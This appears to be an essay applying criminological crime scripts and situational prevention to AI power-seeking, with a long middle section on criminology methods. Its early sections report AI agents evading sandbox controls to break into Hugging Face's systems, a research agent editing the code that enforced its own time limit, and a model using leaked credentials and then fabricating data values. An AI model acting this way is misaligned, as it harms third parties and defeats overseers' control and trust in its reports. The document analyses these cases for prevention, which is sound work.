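# Crime Script Analysis and Situational Prevention Applied to AI Power-Seeking

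## What crime scripts and AI power-seeking have to do with each other

A crime script is a step-by-step account of what an offender must do, and what must be in place, for an offence to succeed. Criminologists use these scripts mainly to find the earliest point where someone can interrupt the sequence with little effort or expense. Situational crime prevention provides ways to interrupt it by changing the immediate setting, for example with a lock, a guard or a clearly posted rule, rather than trying to reform the offender's character. Both methods come from the study of human beings. Can dividing offences into steps also help organise thinking about AI systems that gather resources nobody granted them, or that escape the computing environments built to hold them?

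The question became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges this.

### Agents, sandboxes and rewards

A language model produces text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and let it work through a task over many steps. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes the usual loop, in which a person states an objective in ordinary language, the model draws up a plan, the surrounding software carries it out, and feedback from the environment changes the plan. Each running copy of a model is called an instance, and a developer can run thousands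 at once. Because agents execute code, developers normally put them in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. But agents also need software and data, so a useful sandbox tends to have openings.

Developers train these models partly by scoring what the models do and adjusting them so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The score, or reward, is only a stand-in for what the developers want. Reward hacking is raising the score in ways that defeat the purpose of the task. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes a system that was rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race and learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

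An unsanctioned action is an act outside the scope the agent was given, whatever the reason, which makes it different from reward hacking. The boat hacked its reward without ever leaving its game, so it stayed within its scope. An agent that logs in to a stranger's server because its instructions were vague has acted without sanction but may not have hacked any reward. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, the closest existing study applying criminological theory to AI conduct, insist on keeping such categories separate.

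Misalignment is the broadest of these terms and the hardest to pin down. Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, uses it for unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price has a problem with its competence, not its objective. He adds that misaligned behaviour need not involve seeking power. In his example, a system that runs an electrical grid sends electricity to only one of the two towns it should serve during certain storms. People may suffer badly, but the system has not tried to gain more computers or to stop engineers from removing it.

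### Why almost any goal makes resources useful

The worry about power-seeking starts from the observation that some things are useful for a wide range of final goals. Money buys most things an agent might need. Computing power lets it run for longer or run more copies of itself. Credentials, meaning passwords and access keys, open systems that other people control. Avoiding shutdown helps with nearly every task, because an agent that has been shut down can't finish anything. Philosophers call such things convergent instrumental goals, after an argument that Steve Omohundro made in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. Because they are so widely useful, one can predict an agent's interest in them without knowing its final goal.

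A mild version of this has appeared in a game of hide-and-seek. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players and rewarded them only for staying hidden or for spotting the other side. Both teams learned to seize and lock the movable blocks and ramps, although doing so brought no direct reward. Carlsmith cites the result as a rudimentary case but says it is unclear how much planning was involved.

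His report builds the observation into an argument with six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. The percentages are the probabilities he gave in 2021.

1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which confer power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power would do for those plans (65 percent).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80 percent).
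3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but still look attractive to deploy (40 percent).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, doing more than $1 trillion of damage between them (65 percent).
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity (40 percent).
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

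The first five figures multiply to a little over 5 percent. His overall estimate was also about 5 percent, so the sixth premise adds very little to his doubt. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. He asks readers not to rely heavily on any of these numbers.

The main weak point is the step from "power would help" to "the system will go after it". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that the literature often conflates. The first is that power would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would pursue power. This does not follow from the first, because agents have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about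 other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The third claim, which the six-premise argument needs, is that agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad examines the existing informal arguments and mathematical theorems and finds that none of them establishes this third claim.

Tarsney is somewhat more sympathetic to the claim that power is useful by default. Using a formal model of choice, he finds "at least an element of truth" in it. But many of an agent's options cannot be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goals, and in those cases the result predicts nothing. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

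Later evidence weakens part of Thorstad's case, however. He relies on the moral understanding of language models, and reports that GPT-4o refused and gave the right reasons when he asked whether it would give every living human a tumour to speed up cancer research. But a refusal in conversation is weak evidence of how a model will act in the middle of a long task. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents in the July intrusion realised the attack was out of scope and unethical but joined in anyway. Thorstad's central objection still stands, because breaking into one company falls far short of disempowering humanity.

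Carlsmith had already conceded that this step was a top candidate for where his abstractions might mislead. In a later essay he says he had left the idea "too amorphous", and his revision brings the argument close to criminology. He now holds that, beyond whether an AI system has some reason to seek power, one has to ask how good its best legitimate option is, how much it values what it would gain, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, how likely it is to fail, and how bad failure would be for it. He works through the case of an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system, with even odds of getting away with it and a life on the run if she does. He concludes that developers can shape a system's options as well as its motivations. He compares this to how societies teach children that crime is wrong and also make crime difficult, which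 is situational prevention, though he doesn't call it that.

### Resources for a task, lasting power, control over humans

Discussions of AI power-seeking often run together three kinds of conduct that call for different evidence.

An agent may take resources just to finish its assigned task. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, an article by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, mentions an automated research system that tried to edit the code enforcing its own time limit. Extra time helped with the assigned work, which is enough to explain the attempt. The Hugging Face intrusion was much larger but looks similar, because Wijk and his co-investigators think the agents were mainly trying to understand the program that would score their test.

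Seeking lasting power means keeping money, accounts, access or copies of oneself for use beyond the current task. Carlsmith argues in a later essay that an agent has to care about outcomes far enough ahead for the power to be useful. If a coding task is due in ten minutes, for example, the agent may not have time to break into extra computers and benefit from them. The natural evidence of seeking lasting power is what happens to the resources after the task ends, but the developer usually stops the instance at about that time, so no one can observe whether it would have given anything back.

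Taking control from humans is narrower again. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, an essay on what a takeover attempt would require, reserves the phrase for a system that chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead to takeover. No quantity of stolen computing time establishes that by itself. Humans might also lose control without any AI system aiming at it. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes one such route, in which harms like disinformation and concentrated wealth make each other worse until they amount to a catastrophe. (A threat model, in his usage, is a systematic assessment of a particular mechanism by which AI might lead to catastrophe.)

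Frequent cases of agents taking resources for a task are weak evidence about takeover. For prevention, an agent's goal matters less at the start than at the end. An agent that wants a better test score and one that wants a permanent foothold may both need a working credential and a path out of the sandbox. An engineer who revokes the credential stops either agent without needing to know its goal. Their actions differ later, when the first submits its answer and the second sets up a way to keep running.

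### Conduct first, motive later

For the same reason, one can write a script before settling why the system acted. Carlsmith defines misaligned power-seeking partly by its cause, which must be a problem with the system's objectives. A script needs a simpler definition: gaining or keeping resources, access or freedom from correction beyond what was authorised. Investigators can check that against logs and permissions. In such a script, "actor" refers to the AI system that carries out the steps, and "offender" is reserved for humans because it implies intent and blame.

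Lemieux and Abouzeid were much more confident that autonomous agents carried out the AI incidents of 2026 than they were about why. They graded the two separately, and of the 16 rows in their table, 13 score "high" for confidence that an autonomous agent carried out the incident. Only one, a laboratory experiment on price-setting, scores "high" for confidence in the stated reason. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, revised its explanation of its own incidents between July and September, though nobody doubted that its models had done what the logs recorded.

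In one of the smaller incidents, OpenAI asked a model for county earnings data. The model could not retrieve it, tried throwaway email addresses, searched for leaked access keys, logged in with one, failed again and made up nine values. A script records the order of these steps, which is the same whether the model was indifferent to the rules, badly trained, or following a pattern that had scored well before. Lemieux and Abouzeid place the easiest intervention at the move from failed retrieval to illegitimate means, where a developer can reward the model for stopping and reporting the failure.

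Because a script records the route an actor took but leaves out the motive, it gives little help on its own in predicting what the actor will do once that route is closed. An agent that wants a single answer may well accept an honest way to report failure, while one that wants lasting access presumably would not.

### A young combination

Criminologists have studied AI for decades, but nearly always as a tool for their own research or for human criminals. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) asked the discipline to treat AI agents as actors in their own right and to study what happens when they interact with one another. He calls machine behaviour deviant if it departs from technical or social expectations, unlawful if it breaks a codified rule, and criminal if it falls under criminal law. In 2024, the legal scholars Nerantzi and Sartor had already argued for responding to harm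 by autonomous AI with measures modelled on deterrence.

Applications to actual AI conduct followed in 2026. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, published in October, draws on situational prevention to test whether models take fewer shortcuts when a note says that a human auditor reviews every file change. An earlier simulation by the same team found that several layers of control cut the risk of incidents more than any single control did. In a study published in November, Lemieux and Abouzeid compare 11 families of criminological theory with the year's incidents and find that theories about opportunity and control fit better than theories that depend on human emotion or attachment. They call the study a plausibility probe because they chose incidents that someone had noticed and disclosed, and they don't claim to test causes. The study discusses crime scripts in only a few sentences.

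## How a crime script is built and checked

Criminology took the word "script" from research on how people understand stories. In 1977 the computer scientist Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson proposed that people remember outlines, or scripts, of familiar events. Their favourite example was a restaurant meal, in which a customer enters, waits for a table, gets the menu, orders, eats, gets the bill, pays and leaves. Someone who reads that a man ordered soup and then paid will assume he ate it, because eating is a step in the script. Scripts have variants, which Schank and Abelson called tracks. For example, a cafeteria has no waiter, and a fast-food customer usually pays before eating.

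In 1994 the criminologist Derek Cornish applied the idea to offences in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*. He observed that people designing preventive measures often knew only fragments of how offenders worked, so they concentrated on a few moments, such as the choice of a target. Police officers paid close attention to how thieves disguised stolen cars, which helped with detection, but less to information that might have prevented the thefts. A script covers the whole sequence of an offence, in which the early steps produce, or at least enable, the later ones.

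*Rewriting the Script* (Ekblom and Gill, 2015) reports the criminologist Richard Wortley's objection that the borrowed concept fits crime analysis imperfectly. Abelson was interested in behaviour so routine that people do it without really deciding anything, whereas crime analysts break behaviour down to find the decisions. This mismatch would matter a good deal if the method depended on offenders having scripts in their heads. Cornish set aside the question of whether they do and used the script to organise information about real events. An analyst can therefore write a script for an AI system without a theory of how the system represents its plans.

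### The nine scene functions

Cornish's template, the universal script, has nine scenes, and each scene's function stays much the same across offences. The table lists the scenes alongside his script for taking a car for temporary use, as Dehghanniri reprints it in *Goal-driven Elaboration of Crime Scripts*, a doctoral thesis at University College London.

| Scene function | What the offender does | Taking a car |
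|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Gets tools, knowledge and partners, often somewhere else | Get a screwdriver and a scaffold tube; choose co-offenders |
| Entry | Goes into the setting | Go to a public car park |
| Precondition | Waits for suitable conditions, or creates them | No step listed |
| Instrumental precondition | Settles on a target | Reject cars with alarms; choose an older Ford Cortina |
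| Instrumental initiation | Starts work on the target | Force the lock and get in |
| Instrumental actualisation | Gains control of the target | Defeat the steering lock and start the engine |
| Doing | Carries out the main act | Drive away and use the car |
| Postcondition | Deals with the aftermath | Abandon the car by the next day |
| Exit | Leaves the scene | No step listed |

The three "instrumental" names are clumsy, but they mark useful distinctions. Forcing the door gets a thief into the car without starting it, so a better door lock and a better steering lock interrupt the theft at different points. The two empty rows are also useful, because they prompt the investigator to ask about parts of the crime that nobody mentioned. This is why Cornish preferred a general template to a plan drawn straight from offenders' accounts. A thief describing how he steals cars may talk at length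 about the ignition and forget to mention that he first waited for the attendant to go home.

The order of scenes is flexible. Offenders skip scenes, combine them or go back to earlier ones. Cornish points out that a restaurant is set up to help customers through the script, while an offender works in a hostile setting with people who do not want to take part. Most of what an offender has to learn is therefore how to deal with obstacles, and experienced offenders have alternatives ready for the ones they expect.

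### Tracks, levels and the number of stages

Scripts can be more or less general. In Cornish's example, theft of property includes robbery, which includes robbery from the person, which includes subway mugging. The most specific level, here subway mugging, is called a track, and Cornish thought analysts should normally work at that level. A script for robbery in general could leave out whatever makes a station platform a good place to rob someone, and a preventive measure based on that script might then fail to address it.

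Choosing the right script can require some knowledge of the offender's goal. A joyrider and a thief who supplies an exporter may break into a car in the same way, but the thief also needs somewhere to hide the car and someone to receive it. Cornish was willing to leave the origins of a motive unexplained, but he wanted analysts to identify its direction and strength.

The number of variants grows quickly. Cornish illustrated this with "ringing", in which thieves steal cars, disguise them and sell them on. He divided it into five scenes (theft, concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal), so with only two ways of carrying out each scene there are 2⁵, or 32, routes to the same result. He called the device that generates them a script permutator, and compared it to a slot machine because not every combination wins. Offenders settle on a few that work and keep the others for unusual circumstances.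 Ekblom and Gill describe a script with ten decision points and three options at each, which gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, variations. They question whether that is still a script or is better described as a field of improvisation.

Later analysts have often used fewer than nine stages. *Introducing object-oriented modelling to cybercrime scripting* (Madarie, Weulen Kranenbarg and de Poot, 2024) reports that few cybercrime scripts keep all nine and that some use only three. Part of the reason, in Ekblom and Gill's experience, is that deciding which abstract stage an action belongs to can take more work than analysing the action. Lisa Tompson and Spencer Chainey cut the number to four in their script of illegal waste disposal. Having fewer stages makes a script easier to use, but it can hide places to intervene. If the car-theft script had a single stage called "steal the car", the door lock and the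 steering lock would look like two versions of the same measure.

### From cases to a script

There is no standard procedure for writing a crime script. *Crime scripting* (Dehghanniri and Borrion, 2021) reviews more than 100 scripts published between 1994 and 2018. In a separate paper on the scripting process, Dehghanniri and Borrion note that no publication describes all the work involved. But Cornish's advice and later practice suggest a workable sequence.

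The analyst chooses a narrow offence and starts with one well-documented case. They list every action in order, including legal ones such as renting a van. Beside each action they record who took part (the cast), what those people used (the props), where it happened and what had to be true beforehand. They then check the nine functions for gaps and bring in similar cases. If the cases differ in one scene, the analyst marks an alternative, and if they differ through several scenes, the script may need a separate track. Finally, the analyst tests the script on cases they didn't use to build it. The script needs revision if a new case contains an action that fits nowhere, or if new cases regularly skip a scene marked as necessary.

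Cornish particularly wanted analysts to collect accounts of failed and abandoned attempts, since these show where an offence is hard to carry out. He also recommended asking offenders about specific occasions, because they tend to answer general questions in general terms.

Online offences make the record harder to keep. Madarie and colleagues give the example of Telegram, a messaging service that offenders use as both a tool and a meeting place. They add that "tool" has come to cover anything that is neither a person nor a place, so a web browser and a stolen password go in the same column although they have little in common.

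### A worked example from an online forum

In *Understanding eWhoring*, Hutchings and Pastrana (2019) used all nine functions to script a fraud. "eWhoring" is the offenders' own word for posing online as the person in a set of sexual pictures, usually a young woman whose pictures were stolen, and charging customers for images or a supposed live encounter. The researchers searched thread titles on Hackforums, a large underground forum, for words such as "guide" and used a classifier to remove threads that only asked for help. This left 6,519 posts by 2,401 members in 297 threads. One researcher sorted the contents into scenes and noted what members complained about in each, because complaints often show where someone could intervene.

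In the preparation stage, the offender learns the method from tutorials. Forum members already warned each other that some tutorials were false, and Hutchings and Pastrana suggest encouraging that distrust or persuading the forum's administrators to remove tutorials. At entry, a term used loosely here because there is no physical place to enter, the offender obtains a pack of images, free or for about $20. Offenders are hindered by what members call saturation, which happens when so many people have used the same pictures that websites recognise and block them. Websites could speed this up by sharing a list of digital fingerprints of known images.

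In the precondition scene, the offender invents a name and life story and opens email, chat and payment accounts. Requests to verify a telephone number or bank account frustrated many members. In the next scene, the instrumental precondition, the offender looks for customers. The tutorials recommended 176 websites and applications, 120 of them chatrooms. Some sites detected the advertisements quickly, and one member complained of being banned after about 13 seconds.

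Instrumental initiation is the negotiation over price and proof of identity. Warnings to potential customers might disrupt it. Instrumental actualisation is getting paid, usually through PayPal or Amazon gift cards, and payment companies can respond by closing accounts. The doing scene is the delivery of the images or a faked live show. Service providers could use the list of image fingerprints again in this scene, but only if end-to-end encryption doesn't hide the messages from them.

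Afterwards the offender either blocks the customer or tries to get more money from him. Embarrassed customers rarely go to the police, so one proposed measure is anonymous reporting. To exit, the offender turns the balance into spendable money, sometimes by exchanging gift cards for Bitcoin. Regulating such exchanges would make this harder.

Hutchings and Pastrana also describe five alternative tracks, in which offenders blackmail customers, earn commission by sending them to other sites, infect their computers, take payment and deliver nothing, or trick them into paying twice. Tricking customers into paying twice changes only the payment scene. Offenders who deliver nothing don't have to obtain or send images, so those scenes drop out of the script, and a list of known images would do little against that track.

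Nobody had tested the proposed measures against this fraud. The authors have some evidence about payments from an earlier study of people who sold denial-of-service attacks, which knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. The sellers moved to Bitcoin after PayPal closed their accounts, but their profits still fell. The authors also worry about harm to legitimate sex workers. If a fraudster steals and uses a sex worker's pictures, they could end up on the blocking list and cost her part of her income.

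### Letting a program check the steps

An ordinary script is prose, perhaps with a table, so a missing step is easy to overlook. *Incidents Are Meant for Learning, Not Repeating* (Alrimawi, Pasquale and colleagues, 2019) turns crime scripts into a format that a program can process. In this format, every action has a precondition, which must be true before the action, and a postcondition, which will be true after it. Cornish uses "precondition" differently, as the name of one scene in a script.

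Walking from one room to another looks like this in their notation:

- before: (Room₁{phys} · Actor) | Room₂{phys}
- after: Room₁{phys} | (Room₂{phys} · Actor)

The dot means the room contains the person. The bar means both rooms are in the same structure, such as a floor, and "phys" marks a physical connection between them. If no door connects the rooms, the precondition is false and the program rejects the step. Likewise, a person can plug a laptop into a building's control network only if they are beside a device already connected to it.

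The main example is an intruder who enters a toilet in a research centre, connects a laptop to the building's network through a smart light, and sends malware that disables the air conditioning so that the servers overheat. To find out whether something similar could happen elsewhere, the program replaces details with broader categories. For instance, it replaces the smart light with "computing device", and it may combine several small actions into one. It then takes a model of another building, containing the building's possible states and the actions that lead from one to another, and searches for sequences that satisfy every condition in the right order.

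In one test the team gave the program a three-step pattern: reach a device on the internal network, use it to get access, and collect the data. In a model with 10,000 states, the program found 720 matching sequences. The team filtered these to 40 by keeping the shortest ones with a long stretch in common. With 100,000 states, the program found 216,561 sequences, which the team filtered to 340. Many of the extra sequences differed only in irrelevant actions, but a person reading an incident report probably wouldn't think of even the 340.

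The search has a maximum length, so it misses longer routes. A person still has to judge whether a matching sequence would be dangerous in practice. The results also depend on the model of the building, so if the modeller leaves out a door, the program won't find any route through it. The tests used modelled buildings and incidents inspired by real ones, so they show that the search works on a model, but not that it would have warned anyone about a real break-in.

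### Why analysts produce different scripts

In 2013 Hervé Borrion listed twelve criteria for judging a script: typology, traceability, transparency, consistency, context, completeness, parsimony, precision, uncertainty, usability, ambiguity and accuracy. Completeness and parsimony are in tension, because a complete script includes as much as possible of what significantly affects the likelihood and consequences of the crime, and a parsimonious one leaves out whatever its users don't need.

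Dehghanniri shows that a script containing only the offender's actions can miss a safeguard. His example is a published script of this kind, in which an employee waits for colleagues to leave, uses their computers to create a false customer account, and authorises fictitious invoices. Dehghanniri adds a step in which the organisation confirms each new invoice. The system could then send confirmation requests and emails to both the employee who issued the invoice and that employee's manager, so the offender would have to remove traces from four places.

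Dehghanniri also tested how much scripts depend on who writes them. Twenty-one people watched the same security-camera film of an armed robbery and each wrote a script. All the scripts covered the main stages at least in part, but when he sorted their steps into 40 classes of activity, he found that some were much more complete than others. In a second experiment, three groups wrote scripts from a film of a bank-card theft after receiving different information about how others would use them. People tended to select details that seemed relevant to the stated purpose and ignore the rest. Someone who already favours a control may therefore write a script that makes it look important.

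These results weaken one of the assurances in the eWhoring study. Hutchings and Pastrana say that having a single coder removed any concern about agreement between coders, but it only meant that disagreement could not be observed. They did keep a written record of what each category meant.

Published scripts often give readers little to check. Madarie and colleagues report that the systematic review found studies generally do not describe all the steps in their data collection and analysis. Every script in the review had a prose narrative, half had a table and about a third had a flowchart. Madarie and colleagues also quote Borrion's complaint that "confidence in the produced scripts is almost entirely based on the analyst's credibility". Testing a script on fresh cases would provide a better basis for confidence, but only if the author says clearly enough what would count as a mismatch.

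The choice of data biases a script. Many scripts draw on police records and court documents, which mostly describe people the authorities identified, so the scripts may miss successful and undetected methods. Forum tutorials avoid this problem. Hutchings and Pastrana could find no prosecutions for eWhoring, so court files would have given them nothing to study. But forum members had reasons to keep their most profitable methods to themselves, and a tutorial shows what its writer recommends, which may differ from what people do.

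### Offences nobody has observed

Ekblom and Gill's definition of a script covers a sequence that exists only as a plan, or that someone has carried out only once. Writing a script for such an offence involves less speculation when its parts are familiar, as they often are. Cornish describes how offenders build new crimes from old ones. In the 1980s, for example, some people who had learned to use the telephone system secretly and without paying moved on to computer hacking, where the same skill helped them explore distant networks. An analyst can similarly combine scenes on paper that investigators have observed separately, checking whether each would supply what the next one needs. Analysts can do this by hand with Cornish's permutator, or use the program by Alrimawi and colleagues to search for combinations.

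Analysts usually have to fill some gaps in a script with imagination. Ekblom and Gill say that when detailed evidence is missing, an analyst can either accept a coarser picture or imagine being the perpetrator. Imagining works best when the perpetrator resembles the analyst. In a passage on how biologists avoid assuming an animal's goals, Ekblom and Gill remark that "thinking anteater" is harder than "thinking thief". An analyst writing a script for an AI system will probably have some of the same difficulty, even if the system writes fluent English.

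Cornish warned that hypothetical accounts lack the detail, improvisation and mistakes found in real ones. Mistakes matter especially for prevention because they may give an intruder away. An imagined actor who never tries the wrong password will look harder to catch than a real one. Leaving out improvisation makes the actor look easier to stop, since a real one may get past an obstacle that the analyst thought was final.

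A script for an unobserved offence can still support a definite claim that, with certain permissions, tools and connections in place, each step would provide what the next one needs. Engineers can test that claim by trying individual steps in a copy of the system or, in simple cases, by checking whether a credential still works. They can also test whether revoking the credential closes the route. The script doesn't estimate how often an actor would take that route, and an analyst's failure to think of another is weak evidence that none exists. Analysts can label each step as observed in an incident, reproduced in a test or imagined, so that someone deciding whether to pay for a control can see whether the step it is meant to stop has ever happened.

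## How situational prevention chooses where to intervene

A detailed script usually contains more places to intervene than anyone can act on, and it does not rank them. Situational prevention offers a way to choose. It grew partly out of research in the early 1970s by Ronald Clarke, then at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, into why some young people ran away from training schools, which were residential institutions for young offenders. Clarke (2012) recalls in *Opportunity makes the thief. Really?* that the schools' surroundings and routines explained running away better than the young people's personalities did. His conclusion that a government could reduce crime by removing opportunities, without changing anyone's character, was highly contentious among criminologists at the time.

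### What offenders weigh up

This approach is based on Clarke and Cornish's rational choice perspective, which assumes that people commit crimes to gain something, such as money, excitement, prestige or power over someone, and that they weigh the likely gain against the effort and risk. Willison's *Understanding the Perpetration of Employee Computer Crime in the Organisational Context* (2006) applies this perspective to computer security and distinguishes two kinds of decision. Involvement decisions are about whether to take up crime, continue with it or give it up. Event decisions arise during a particular crime, as when a burglar chooses a house, a way in and what to take. Willison concentrates on event decisions, partly because upbringing and social class seem to have little influence on who becomes involved in computer fraud.

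Offenders are "rational" here only in a limited sense, because they often decide with little time or information. A burglar may have only a few minutes and a view from the pavement, so he has to guess whether the alarm box on the wall is connected to anything. *Computer science* (Hartel and Junger, 2019), a chapter of a crime science handbook, describes how researchers build the same limit into computer simulations of crime by letting simulated offenders act only on local knowledge. Prevention can therefore work by changing what offenders believe. A dummy alarm box makes a burglary look riskier and costs almost nothing, though it works only until somebody tests it.

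Conscience also affects which crimes a person will commit. Willison points out that someone prepared to shoplift may not be prepared to mug an elderly person. People who feel guilty often look for an excuse, such as "I was just borrowing it", and a clear rule can remove that excuse.

### Handlers, guardians and place managers

Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed routine activity theory in 1979 to explain changes in American crime rates between 1947 and 1974. Ife, Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime*, summarise the theory as requiring a motivated offender and a suitable target to meet at the same time and place, with no capable guardian there. Crime can therefore rise even if no more people are willing to offend, for instance because more homes stand empty during the day. The meeting can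 also happen over a network. Ife and colleagues cite evidence that botnets, networks of hijacked computers, are busiest by day, when people are using the machines.

Criminologists later added three roles for people with some control over the offender, the target or the place. DocMcKee's *Section 4.1*, an online teaching text, gives the usual definitions. A handler knows the offender well and can restrain them, as a parent, friend or probation officer might. A guardian protects the target, as the police or a private security guard does. A place manager is responsible for behaviour in a particular setting, as a bar owner or bus driver is.

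A capable guardian against theft has to notice the theft while it is happening, recognise it as theft, and have the means and authority to intervene or to call someone who can arrive in time. A night watchman who sees a theft on a screen but has no telephone and no key to the warehouse can do little to stop it. Hartel and Junger make a similar point about audit trails, the records of what users did on a computer system. An audit trail does not prevent a crime by itself, although knowing that it exists may deter someone.

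Definitions of "capable guardian" vary. College of Policing's *What is situational crime prevention?* (2022) includes locks as well as police officers. But a lock can only resist picking, not detect it. Reserving "guardian" for a person or system that can respond makes it easier to see when a setting has many barriers but nobody watching them.

### The 25 techniques

In 2003 Cornish and Clarke sorted preventive measures into 25 techniques in five groups. The examples below are theirs, as Willison reprints them.

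| Group | Techniques | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the effort | Harden targets, control access, screen exits, deflect offenders, control tools and weapons | Steering locks on cars |
| Increase the risks | Extend guardianship, assist natural surveillance, reduce anonymity, use place managers, strengthen formal surveillance | Two clerks in a convenience store |
| Reduce the rewards | Conceal targets, remove targets, identify property, disrupt markets, deny benefits | Ink tags on shop goods |
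| Reduce provocations | Reduce frustration and stress, avoid disputes, reduce emotional arousal, neutralise peer pressure, discourage imitation | Separate enclosures for rival football fans |
| Remove excuses | Set rules, post instructions, alert conscience, assist compliance, control drugs and alcohol | Litter bins |

Many measures fit more than one technique in the table. Hartel and Junger compared seven reviews that had sorted computer security measures into these techniques and found that two treated encryption as hardening the target, while others treated it as denying benefits. Both are reasonable, because encrypting a laptop's disk makes a thief work harder to read the data and makes the laptop worth less if he fails. Such disagreements do little harm if people use the table to think of measures they might otherwise miss.

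Willison applied it this way to an international standard for information security. He found or thought of measures for 20 of the 25 techniques, but had none for disrupting markets or for four of the five techniques for reducing provocations. Hartel and Junger's table has the same four gaps under provocations, although one of their seven reviews was partly Willison's own work. Perhaps offices rarely provoke people into computer crime, or perhaps security staff had not thought to look for provocations.

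### Whether a setting can supply the motive

The group on provocations was added to the table because of Richard Wortley's criticism of the previous version, which had 16 techniques. Wortley argued that it assumed an offender who was already motivated, or at least tempted, and that a setting can also create a motive. He called the features of a setting that do this precipitators and divided them into four kinds.

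Prompts bring an act to mind or set an example, as when a customer sees other people shoplifting. Pressures come from other people, such as a boss who tells a bookkeeper to falsify the accounts. Permissions weaken moral restraint, for instance through the belief that everyone takes bribes. Provocations, such as crowding, noise or equipment that keeps failing, cause stress or anger. In Wortley's two-stage model, these precipitators first ready a person to act, and the person then weighs the costs and benefits. If nothing in the setting readies the person, the second stage may never begin.

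Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, agreed with Wortley that motivation matters, that many of his proposed measures were useful, and that situational prevention can sometimes backfire. They treated motivation as given in their own work because they thought it usually came from earlier choices and circumstances in an offender's life. They objected that most crimes do not fit Wortley's account, in which the setting itself readies a previously unmotivated person to offend. Precipitators might therefore matter only for particular settings, crimes and offenders. Even so, they expanded the classification to 25 techniques to address some of his concerns.

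Many measures help whichever side is right. Removing a ladder from a garden helps whether it would have given a passer-by the idea of burglary or made a planned burglary easier. The dispute matters when a barrier fails. If the problem is opportunity, the natural response is to strengthen the barrier. But Wortley warned that controlling opportunities too tightly can increase the pressure to offend, and that conspicuous barriers can provoke people. In that case it may be better to remove the source of frustration. The same choice arises when an AI agent's task has no honest solution.

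### Finding the cheapest condition to remove

To combine a script with the techniques, the analyst lists the conditions that the offender depends on in each scene and sets aside any that honest people need for their work. They then use the five groups of techniques to think of ways to remove the remaining conditions, and compare how much money and effort each would take and how much time and annoyance it would impose on honest people. Removing a condition that several tracks share is worth more money and effort.

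Willison's main example is the invoice fraud whose script Dehghanniri later extended with a confirmation step. It happened at a British local council and cost £15,000 in total. The council's system split access to the invoicing process among employees, so the offender needed his colleagues' computers, which they left unlocked when they went out. The table pairs the controls Willison suggests with the conditions they would remove.

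| Scene | What the employee does | Condition he depends on | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Gets a job at the council | The employer does not discover his intentions | Screen applicants |
| Precondition | Waits for colleagues to leave | The office empties | Stagger breaks; have staff sign in and out |
| Instrumental precondition | Uses colleagues' computers | The computers stay unlocked | Lock idle computers automatically; require fingerprints |
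| Instrumental initiation | Opens the invoicing programs | An unlocked computer is enough to open them | Require a password for each program |
| Instrumental actualisation | Creates a false customer account | One person can create an account | Require two people to approve it |
| Doing | Authorises false invoices | Nobody checks the records or spending in time | Audit computer logs; monitor budgets |

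The entry scene has no control, because the employee was allowed to be there. Felson calls offences of this kind specialised access crimes. Screening applicants can make up for the missing control only if the employee took the job in order to steal. Willison acknowledges that an employee may instead decide to steal years later, after a grievance or a divorce, and no check at hiring would reveal that.

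Willison does not assess the burden of the remaining controls, but they can be roughly compared. Staggered breaks change everyone's schedule, and the colleagues who stay behind may not be watching. Locking idle computers automatically delays honest staff by a few seconds each time they return, and it works even if they forget to lock their computers, but it would not stop a thief who knew a colleague's password.

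Requiring two people to approve a new account seems stronger because it applies however the thief logged in, but it depends on the computers being locked or the second person working somewhere he can't reach. In this fraud he could use several colleagues' computers, so he might have walked to the next desk and given the second approval himself. A checklist of controls would show both measures as present, but not that the approval rule could fail if the computers were left unlocked. Audits and budget checks come late, perhaps after he has spent the money, but they may catch a method that nobody put in the script.

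The size of the loss limits how much is worth spending to prevent it. A council that spent £50,000 a year to prevent this one fraud would lose more than the thief took. A control that also blocks other frauds is easier to justify, which is a reason to write scripts for several offences before buying any controls.

### Whether crime simply moves elsewhere

Critics have long said that situational prevention only moves crime around. They argue that if poverty, addiction or a settled criminal disposition drives offenders, blocking one opportunity will send them to look for another. *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009), a guide for American police, lists five forms of displacement: offenders may change the time, place, target or method, or switch to a different offence. Crime can also fall in places or at times that the measure did not cover. This diffusion of benefits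 may occur because offenders are unsure how far the measure extends.

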